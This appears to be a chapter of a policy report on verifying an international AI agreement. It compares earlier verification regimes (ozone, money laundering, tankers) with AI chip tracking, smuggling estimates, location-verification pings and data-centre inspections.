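Insurers and registries can also stop being effective checks when enough shipowners no longer need honest ones. The "shadow fleet" consists of ageing tankers that carry oil, mostly Russian, in breach of sanctions. Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* reports that fake ship registers and forged insurance certificates are so common that governments struggle to tell a badly run register from one that doesn't exist. Baltic states routinely ask these tankers for proof of insurance, but a certificate is useful only if officials can confirm that the insurer is real.

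### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Hundreds of millions of people owned something that contained them, but relatively few companies made them, and the American firm DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world output in the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore put limits on supply and left consumers alone. A country's consumption under the treaty is a piece of bookkeeping:

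consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments can calculate this from factory and customs records, without tracking who owns refrigerators. The treaty excludes chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products.

Limits on the supply of CFCs would have achieved little if production had moved to countries outside the Montreal Protocol. Members therefore had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, with an exception for non-members that could show they were following the rules anyway. The ban removed most of the profit from staying out, because a country that did so lost both customers and suppliers. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. The ban was one reason, but the treaty also had a fund that paid developing countries to switch, and the big producers had substitutes to sell. We don't know how many countries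 would have joined without the ban.

Members had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and by then reported production was close to zero. CFC-11, used mainly in foam, continued to leak from old foam and equipment, and scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster as this stock ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had slowed instead. The concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

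They converted these measurements into emissions with a simple model of how air mixes and how fast the gas breaks down. Emissions averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and rose to about 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%.

A change in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have produced a similar slowdown, but more detailed simulations suggested that it accounted for at most half of the apparent rise in emissions. The gap between concentrations in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and the simulations reproduced such a widening only when emissions went up. Demolished buildings were an unlikely source because the old foam would have had to start leaking much faster. A wave of demolition should also have shown up early in American emissions, which were falling. Montzka and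 colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

A station on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, gave the first indication of where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. After 2012, autumn air samples with extra CFC-11 also tended to contain extra amounts of other industrial gases, including some that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. The researchers traced the winds back from the station and found that the most polluted air had come from there.

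Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search in 2019 using data from two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Instruments there record a spike whenever the wind carries polluted air past them. By combining many spikes with weather records, they could estimate how much gas each area released. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounts for 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but large parts of the world have no station near enough to confirm this.

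Investigators on the ground identified companies using CFC-11, which the air samples could not do. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, in foam. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level of 2008–2012. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement caused the drop, although the air measurements show only that emissions fell.

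Monitoring uncovered the illegal production, but the first publication came about five years after the rise began. By then, much of the gas was locked inside new foam, from which it will leak for decades. The production was entirely missing from the treaty's records because the plants did not appear in anyone's accounts. Having few lawful producers makes declared production easy to check, but it does not prevent someone from opening an undeclared plant, and CFC-11 is simple enough for a small plant to make.

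The monitoring stations were outside China, so they could operate without its permission. China's treaty membership mattered for the response because the government had already accepted that production was illegal and could act against its own companies without making new concessions.

### Money laundering

Criminals launder money by disguising where it came from so that they can spend it. Police rarely see this happen, but most large sums pass through a bank. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations that governments are supposed to turn into law. The central ones require banks to identify their customers and the real owners of any company that opens an account. Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Proposals for customer checks by cloud providers copy this model.

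The FATF sends experts from other governments to review each country, and more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to reviews by the FATF or a regional partner. The reviewers grade a country's laws against the 40 recommendations, and since 2013 they have also graded how well the system works in practice. The FATF cannot fine a bank or a state, but it can put countries with serious gaps on a "grey list" while they fix them. The worst cases, such as North Korea, go on the "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take protective measures against them.

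Listing by the FATF leads countries to change their laws. In 2000 it published its first list of 15 uncooperative jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Panama. All three passed new laws and were off the list within a year. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international lending, which suggests that foreign banks did much of the enforcing. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Such estimates are rough because listed countries differ from others in many ways, but governments have good reason to take the threat of listing seriously.

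By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. These laws seem to have had little effect on the flow of criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of illicit flows. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that 1.1% of criminal profits in the EU were confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Nobody can measure the total precisely, and seizures don't reflect crimes deterred because laundering had become harder or more expensive. Still, even if the true percentages were several times higher, the vast majority of the money would have remained untouched.

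For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would stay anonymous. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. Listing may have caused this difference, since the FATF put several havens on its list in 2000 and has never listed the United States. The difference also suggests that a regime run by powerful states may be least strict with those states. That would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, because the most important developers are in the United States and China.

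Banks have a conflict of interest as enforcers because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to report. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, and the bank later judged a large part of it suspicious. The branch was very profitable, and a manager's internal warnings did not quickly stop the business. Regulators have tried to change the incentive with large fines, but a bank can also protect itself from them by reporting almost everything. American financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up.

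### When intermediaries help

An intermediary here is a firm that stands between the person who might break a rule and the means to do it. Shipyards and banks are both intermediaries, but shipyards had a much easier job.

| | Tanker equipment | CFC production | Bank checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Are there few of them?** | Fairly few shipyards and classification societies | Few lawful producers, but small illegal plants could open | Many thousands of banks and other firms |
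| **What could they lose?** | Their reputation, and for the owner the use of the ship | Lawful producers had markets to protect, illegal plants had little | Fines or a licence, set against fees from the customer |
| **Does the check come before the harm?** | Yes, before the first voyage | Yes for lawful production and trade | Sometimes, though many reports follow the payment |
| **Is there an independent signal of cheating?** | Yes, any port inspector can look for the tanks | Yes, but air samples took years to reveal a rise | Rarely, apart from leaks and whistleblowers |

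The independent signal may matter most, although three regimes are too few to prove it. Without one, an intermediary that does its job badly looks much the same as one with honest customers. The FATF's reviewers face this problem when they judge whether a small number of reports means little crime or little effort.

Chip manufacture comes closest to the tanker case. It has very few firms, which have large businesses to lose and can refuse a sale before any training begins. But there is no signal after the sale, because a smuggled chip releases no gas that a distant station could detect. A state that had accepted monitoring could supply part of that signal by letting inspectors compare chips with sales records. Cloud providers are more like banks. A handful are very large, but many are small, and the customer who needs the closest check may also pay the most. Their advantage over banks is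 that a long training run gives them weeks to notice something and stop it. When a developer trains a model on its own chips and publishes it on its own website, there may be no intermediary on which to place a duty.

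## Chip manufacture, sale and tracking

An AI chip passes through at least half a dozen companies before it is used in a data centre. Only a few companies can do the early steps, and they keep detailed records. The later steps are ordinary buying and selling, which almost anyone can do, and smugglers have exploited this.

### From the lithography machine to the owner

A lithography machine prints circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The most advanced chips require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML's customers include foundries, which make chips that other companies design. Foundries cut each wafer into dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing. TSMC is by far the largest foundry and makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

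An AI die also needs very fast memory beside it. Three companies make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A packaging company, often TSMC itself, joins the die and the memory into a finished chip.

Nvidia designs most of these chips but usually doesn't sell them directly to their users. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can get involved at each sale.

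| Step | Companies | Where | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lithography machines** | ASML alone for the most advanced | Netherlands | Export licences, service visits |
| **Foundries** | TSMC, far ahead of Samsung, Intel and SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | Design files, orders, wafer counts |
| **Memory** | Three make nearly all | South Korea, United States | Sales to chip designers and packagers |
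| **Chip design** | Nvidia, then AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others | Mostly United States and China | Serial numbers, first buyers |
| **Servers** | Perhaps a dozen large makers | Mostly United States, Taiwan and China | Invoices, shipping papers |
| **Resale** | Unknown, including shell companies | Anywhere | Invoices, sometimes false |

Inspectors can check records from one step against records from another. Each H200, a newer version of the H100 with more memory, has six memory stacks, so a million H200s need six million stacks. If a designer reported a million H200s but had bought nine million stacks, inspectors would want to know where the other three million went.

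Many of these companies are outside the United States, but American law still applies to them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes how the United States claims control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts and never enter the country. In December 2024, the United States also began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory.

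An international agreement would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to accept duties of their own. The Netherlands and South Korea could sign it. Including Taiwan would be harder, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. As a precedent, the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an arrangement that involves the United States.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

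American export rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die when it took apart a Huawei processor in October 2024.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that more than 2 million chips reached Huawei through front companies. John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on China, calls Sophgo a Huawei front in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

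This happened at one of the most concentrated points in the supply chain. Having only one large foundry to watch did not help, because TSMC was wrong about who its customer was. It knew the dies' size and approximate transistor count, but relied on Sophgo to say who would use them.

The United States responded in January 2025 with a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes with a 16-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip. Such a chip needs a licence. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out, the original rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption:

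- A designer that BIS trusts attests that the chip's performance is below the limit. The rules measure this as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The main limit is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 16,000.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion.
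- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests to the transistor count.

The transistor tests are harder for a front company to cheat than the performance test, because a foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count from the die area and the density of its own process, without relying on the customer's figures. The performance test depends on the designer's honesty, so BIS sorts designers by how much it trusts them.

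"Approved" designers are on a list of companies that BIS considers low risk. "Authorized" designers are not yet on the list but come from Taiwan or a country that the United States treats as a close partner. Foundries must do extra customer checks and reporting for authorized designers (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, 2025). Authorized status is temporary. BIS (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants can count as authorized for 180 days.

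For a year and a half, foundries could not be sure the rule still applied. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule on chip exports, and Moolenaar warned that this left the foundry checks in doubt. According to him, foundries mostly kept doing the checks.

A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, settled the question and made the checks stricter. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the transistor tests no longer suffice for designers in China and other countries that already faced chip controls, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers, and any whose parent company is in one of those countries, generally need to be approved or authorized. The rule also covers Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres.

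Restricted AI chips now need a licence for any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this affects designers in Israel, who cannot become authorized and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

These rules would make Sophgo's order much harder to place today. A front company in Taiwan or Europe whose documents looked legitimate might still be able to place such an order, though the foundry would have to check and report on it. Few companies design advanced AI chips, so vetting each of them is far more practical than vetting every server buyer.

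### Smuggling after the first sale

Estimates of smuggling into China start from more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. These give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have used statistical models to estimate the rest. In simplified form, the problem is:

total chips smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ (1 − share that stays hidden)

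Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips vary widely because nobody knows what share of smuggling stays hidden. For example, if known cases involved 50,000 chips (an invented figure), the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and 500,000 with 90% hidden.

CNAS estimates that between about 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the central figure would be 10% of China's capacity for training AI, and the high end would be 40%. Tavenner cites another estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Tom's Hardware reports in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* that Epoch AI attributes about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, to smuggling.

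If each of the 450,000 chips matched an H100, they could carry out fifteen 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Huawei got more than four times that number of dies through front companies, although its chips are weaker and some use two dies each.

Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters. A spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors found, and half of one percent of 20 million chips would be 100,000, more than three times what the 100-day run needs.

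Trade records show much less than the models estimate. C4ADS, an American non-profit that searches such records, found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. It also found that Chinese research institutions bought 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, over seven months. Purchases through shell companies were the largest category and are the hardest to trace through records.

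The Super Micro case involves far larger sums. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged people linked to the American server maker over servers that travelled through Taiwan and South-East Asia to China in unmarked boxes. According to prosecutors' figures reported in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

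Prosecutors also say the accused used replica servers to fool inspectors. A broker has since pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), but that plea does not prove the charges against the others. If the replica allegation is true, an inspector who only counts boxes can be fooled quite cheaply. The inspector would have to switch the machines on and check each chip's identity.

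Finished models can also contain some evidence of the chips used to make them. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, whose arrangement depends on the type of chip that generated them. Some of this pattern can survive training. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue reported that six published models from four Chinese companies carried the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that his method also gave the right answer for all 24 models he tested whose developers had named their hardware.

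The method is new, and other researchers would need to confirm it. It identifies the type of chip but not its location, so the Chinese companies could have rented Blackwell chips abroad, which was legal for much of this period. It also works only on published models.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump also agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which is less advanced than Blackwell. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

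*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. The number approved is almost twice the larger estimate of the number smuggled over two years. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and said in November that it had stopped.

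By then China was blocking them too. Its government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number doesn't fit with Nvidia's sales for the quarter, because the $2.4 billion would work out to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Some chips may have arrived in other months, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold. A shared register would resolve discrepancies like this in minutes.

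The chips in Hong Kong show that China can stop imports at its border when it wants to. Tom's Hardware reports that the authorities often ignore smuggled chips, so the amount of smuggling depends partly on what the government tolerates. If China joined an agreement, its customs service could check arrivals against the seller's records, which would give inspectors two independent counts of every legal shipment.

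### Registers, inspections and pings

A register is a list of chips with their serial numbers, owners and locations. It allows the same kind of bookkeeping that the IAEA uses for nuclear material:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips destroyed

Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium because there is no measurement error. But an owner could report a working chip as broken and move it elsewhere, so inspectors would need to see any chip reported as broken.

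Parts of a register already exist. Under the November 2026 rule, companies that send chips without a licence to American-owned customers in the five newly controlled countries must report monthly to BIS, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An international register would need the same details for every sale, including sales inside China, and for chips that owners already have.

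A register has to be checked to be reliable, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In-person inspections work well, but they are expensive and BIS has few staff. A video tour costs less, but an owner could stage it or fake the footage with AI. Avellar would therefore start with an automatic check and send inspectors if something looked odd.

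The leading automatic check is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place, a "landmark", sends the chip a message. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that its maker built in, which shows that this particular chip replied. The delay then limits how far away it can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's response arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the sender. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. The owner can make the chip look farther away by slowing its response, but cannot make it look nearer.

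Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore times its answers. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. An answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. Radio and laser links through the air are faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second, but even with those, a chip that answered within 10 milliseconds would have to be within 1,500 km of Singapore.

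Location is harder to verify in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's answer within little more than 1 millisecond to prove that the chip was still in Vietnam. The chip also needs time to sign the answer, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance.

A smuggler with physical access to a chip might extract its key, put the key in another device in Malaysia and send the chip to China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences between them, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

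A chip does not respond if it is switched off, in a warehouse or on a network without internet access. A list of unresponsive chips therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives inspectors somewhere to start. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025). Parties to an agreement could use seals and trackers openly.

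### What CSET's simulations found

*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, CSET, 2026) compares five groups of tracking methods: in-person visits, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes pings. It assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person visits and pings met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

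They then simulated over 10 million scenarios to estimate what visits and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, pings still have serious limitations, visits are useful for following up suspicious results, and nobody can know how much smuggling either would deter.

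The result holds in every scenario, but all the scenarios come from the same model. They also compare methods by value for money, which matters most to an agency with a small budget. The parties to an international agreement might care more about how many chips a method misses, and would probably pay for many visits if that number were high.

Checking a chip's location by ping is cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Either figure is small compared with the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro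 case.

Pings are harder to trust between rivals than under export controls. The United States can trust the keys in Nvidia's chips because an American company put them there. But China's government could press Huawei to make duplicate keys, and the American government could ask the same of Nvidia. Each side would probably insist on in-person visits or physical fingerprints for chips made by the other's manufacturers.

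### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

It is not yet law. Congressional leaders have attached it to the annual defence bill, along with two related measures. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the last senator whose consent they needed had agreed, but neither chamber had voted on the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law.

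The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. It would also require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

Industry groups oppose the tracking requirement. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet called it "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether it was technically feasible. Some critics also doubt that companies could meet the bill's 180-day deadline, since major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters answer that recent Nvidia chips already contain the necessary keys and need only new software.

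Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would burden honest companies, that smugglers could route pings through other computers, and that hackers would target the system. Rerouting would not defeat a well-designed ping, because a detour only adds delay. Hacking is a more serious concern, since a list of every chip's location would be valuable to a spy or a military planner.

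Nvidia also fears that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. China's internet regulator has questioned the company about possible "backdoors", hidden features that would give outsiders access. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other feature that limits what a chip can do. That may not reassure a Chinese buyer, who would still have to install an American company's software to report where the chips are.

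The claim that tracking is infeasible has become harder to defend. After American officials linked Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, to smuggling, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install Nvidia's location software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia says tens of millions are in service, so the software covers about 1% of them at most.

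### Will chips stay scarce enough to control?

All of this assumes that anyone who wants to train a powerful model needs chips that only a few companies can supply. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that this assumption is outdated because high demand makes smuggling hard to stop and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It adds that using AI throughout an economy, which often takes only small models, matters more than it did. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a very capable model at a much lower cost than its American competitors.

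China is also making more of its own chips. In 2025, Transformer cited reports of a plan to triple AI chip production the following year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export bans speed this up by protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, thinks sales would help China's chipmakers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang has a financial interest in selling chips to China, and Amodei competes with Chinese AI companies.

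The H200 case is evidence against Huang's view. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that allowing sales helped Chinese developers in the short term but did not seem to slow China's effort to replace American chips. When the United States offered the chips, China limited imports. China seems likely to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells.

Controls are also limited because a ban on new sales does not affect chips already in use, which stay valuable for a long time. Servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip more than five years old, have tripled in price as demand has grown.

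These are good reasons to doubt that export controls can keep China from developing advanced AI, though controls can still slow it down. In 2025 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything Chinese factories could make, and the smugglers' profits suggest that Chinese buyers valued the chips highly. Chatham House itself wants to keep export controls and add other measures, including compute thresholds.

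An agreement to count chips would depend much less on scarcity than export controls do. Export controls are meant to deny chips to a state, so every new Chinese factory weakens them. If China had agreed to have its chips counted, a new factory would only give inspectors another site to cover. They could compare wafers, memory and finished chips at SMIC, China's largest foundry, as they could at TSMC. China would have more reason to cooperate if counting let it keep its chips and buy more, but little reason if the United States used the register to decide what to cut off next.

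Better algorithms are a problem for both approaches, but a register can adapt by covering smaller holdings, at a higher cost. Inspectors could check the first declaration of existing chips against old sales records. Smuggled chips would be the most awkward to declare, because their owners would have to admit how they arrived. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might get more of them registered.

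A state could still cheat by building a secret foundry. This is much harder than opening a small CFC plant, because a foundry that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars and needs lithography machines that few companies can build. The machines need regular maintenance, so the manufacturer's engineers usually know where they are. If American pressure stops ASML from servicing machines in China, Chinese production may slow, but fewer outsiders would know what is in the factories.

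## Finding and inspecting data centres

A register lists where chips should be, but someone still has to check that they are there and that none have been left off the list. Most of the chips will be in data centres, some of them very large. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, can supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts, more than any other AI site. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has less power (946 megawatts) but more computing capacity (about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle). Running at 40% of its peak performance, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

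### What is visible from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure these sites. They begin with company announcements, news reports and social media. They then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites have rows of large fans on the roof or beside the building.
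- Backup generators. These are usually diesel engines standing in a line along the building.
- A substation, where the site connects to the electricity grid. American substations usually stand in the open. Chinese ones are often inside a building, but the cables coming out are still visible.

After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Even free satellite images show land being cleared, which can happen a year or more before any chips arrive.

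Permits and other records add detail about data centres. In the United States, a data centre's diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the owner, the number of buildings and the generators' capacity. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers can also help. Other countries may publish much less, but parties to an agreement could make up for this by giving each other the permits and power contracts for every large site. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that parties promise not to interfere with satellite monitoring, as in the nuclear treaties.

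To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI's researchers count its cooling units and measure the fans. They then calculate:

power for computers = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computers ÷ power per chip, including supporting equipment

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They expect about 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if they estimate 100 megawatts, the true value is usually between about 70 and 140. Errors can be larger, as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far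 too much for a building of that size.

Because a picture of the roof doesn't show which chips are underneath, the researchers usually infer the type from what the owner is thought to have bought a few months earlier. This inference greatly affects the estimate of a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas Colossus 2 needs about 850. An observer who assumed that Huawei's site had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about 2.5. An observer could also underestimate the capacity of a Chinese site full of smuggled Nvidia chips by assuming that it used less efficient ones.

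Outsiders often don't know who is renting the computers either, or what the chips are computing.

The 96 sites Epoch AI covers contain roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts. Others are large but hard to recognise. A standard Amazon data centre, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Governments should be able to find more because they have spies and more powerful satellites, and because Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites and on the United States.

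Rival governments would need a method that both could repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but gives little detail on how to analyse the satellite images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its own model privately.

### Checking a declared site

Inspectors could start work almost immediately with existing technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its researchers also wrote the strictest of the draft agreements, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out in full. Combining the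 two gives an inspection along these lines:

1. The state declares the site. The draft asks for its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would have 120 days to do this and would update the list at least every 90 days.
2. Analysts compare the declaration with outside evidence. If a site has 10,000 declared H100s but enough cooling for 50,000, the owner may be planning to expand, or may have left something out.
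3. Inspectors visit and make an inventory. They walk through the whole building, count the racks of servers and check that the rooms match the plans.
4. They pick chips at random from the declared list and check each one's identity.
5. They put seals on the equipment, which break if anyone opens it.
6. They install cameras to watch the chips and the exits between visits.
7. They come back, preferably at short notice. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

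Random sampling saves inspectors from having to check every chip. If they choose chips independently, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − missing share)^(number checked)

Suppose 1% of the declared chips are missing. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that 300 randomly picked chips are all there is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 chips therefore finds at least one missing about 95% of the time.

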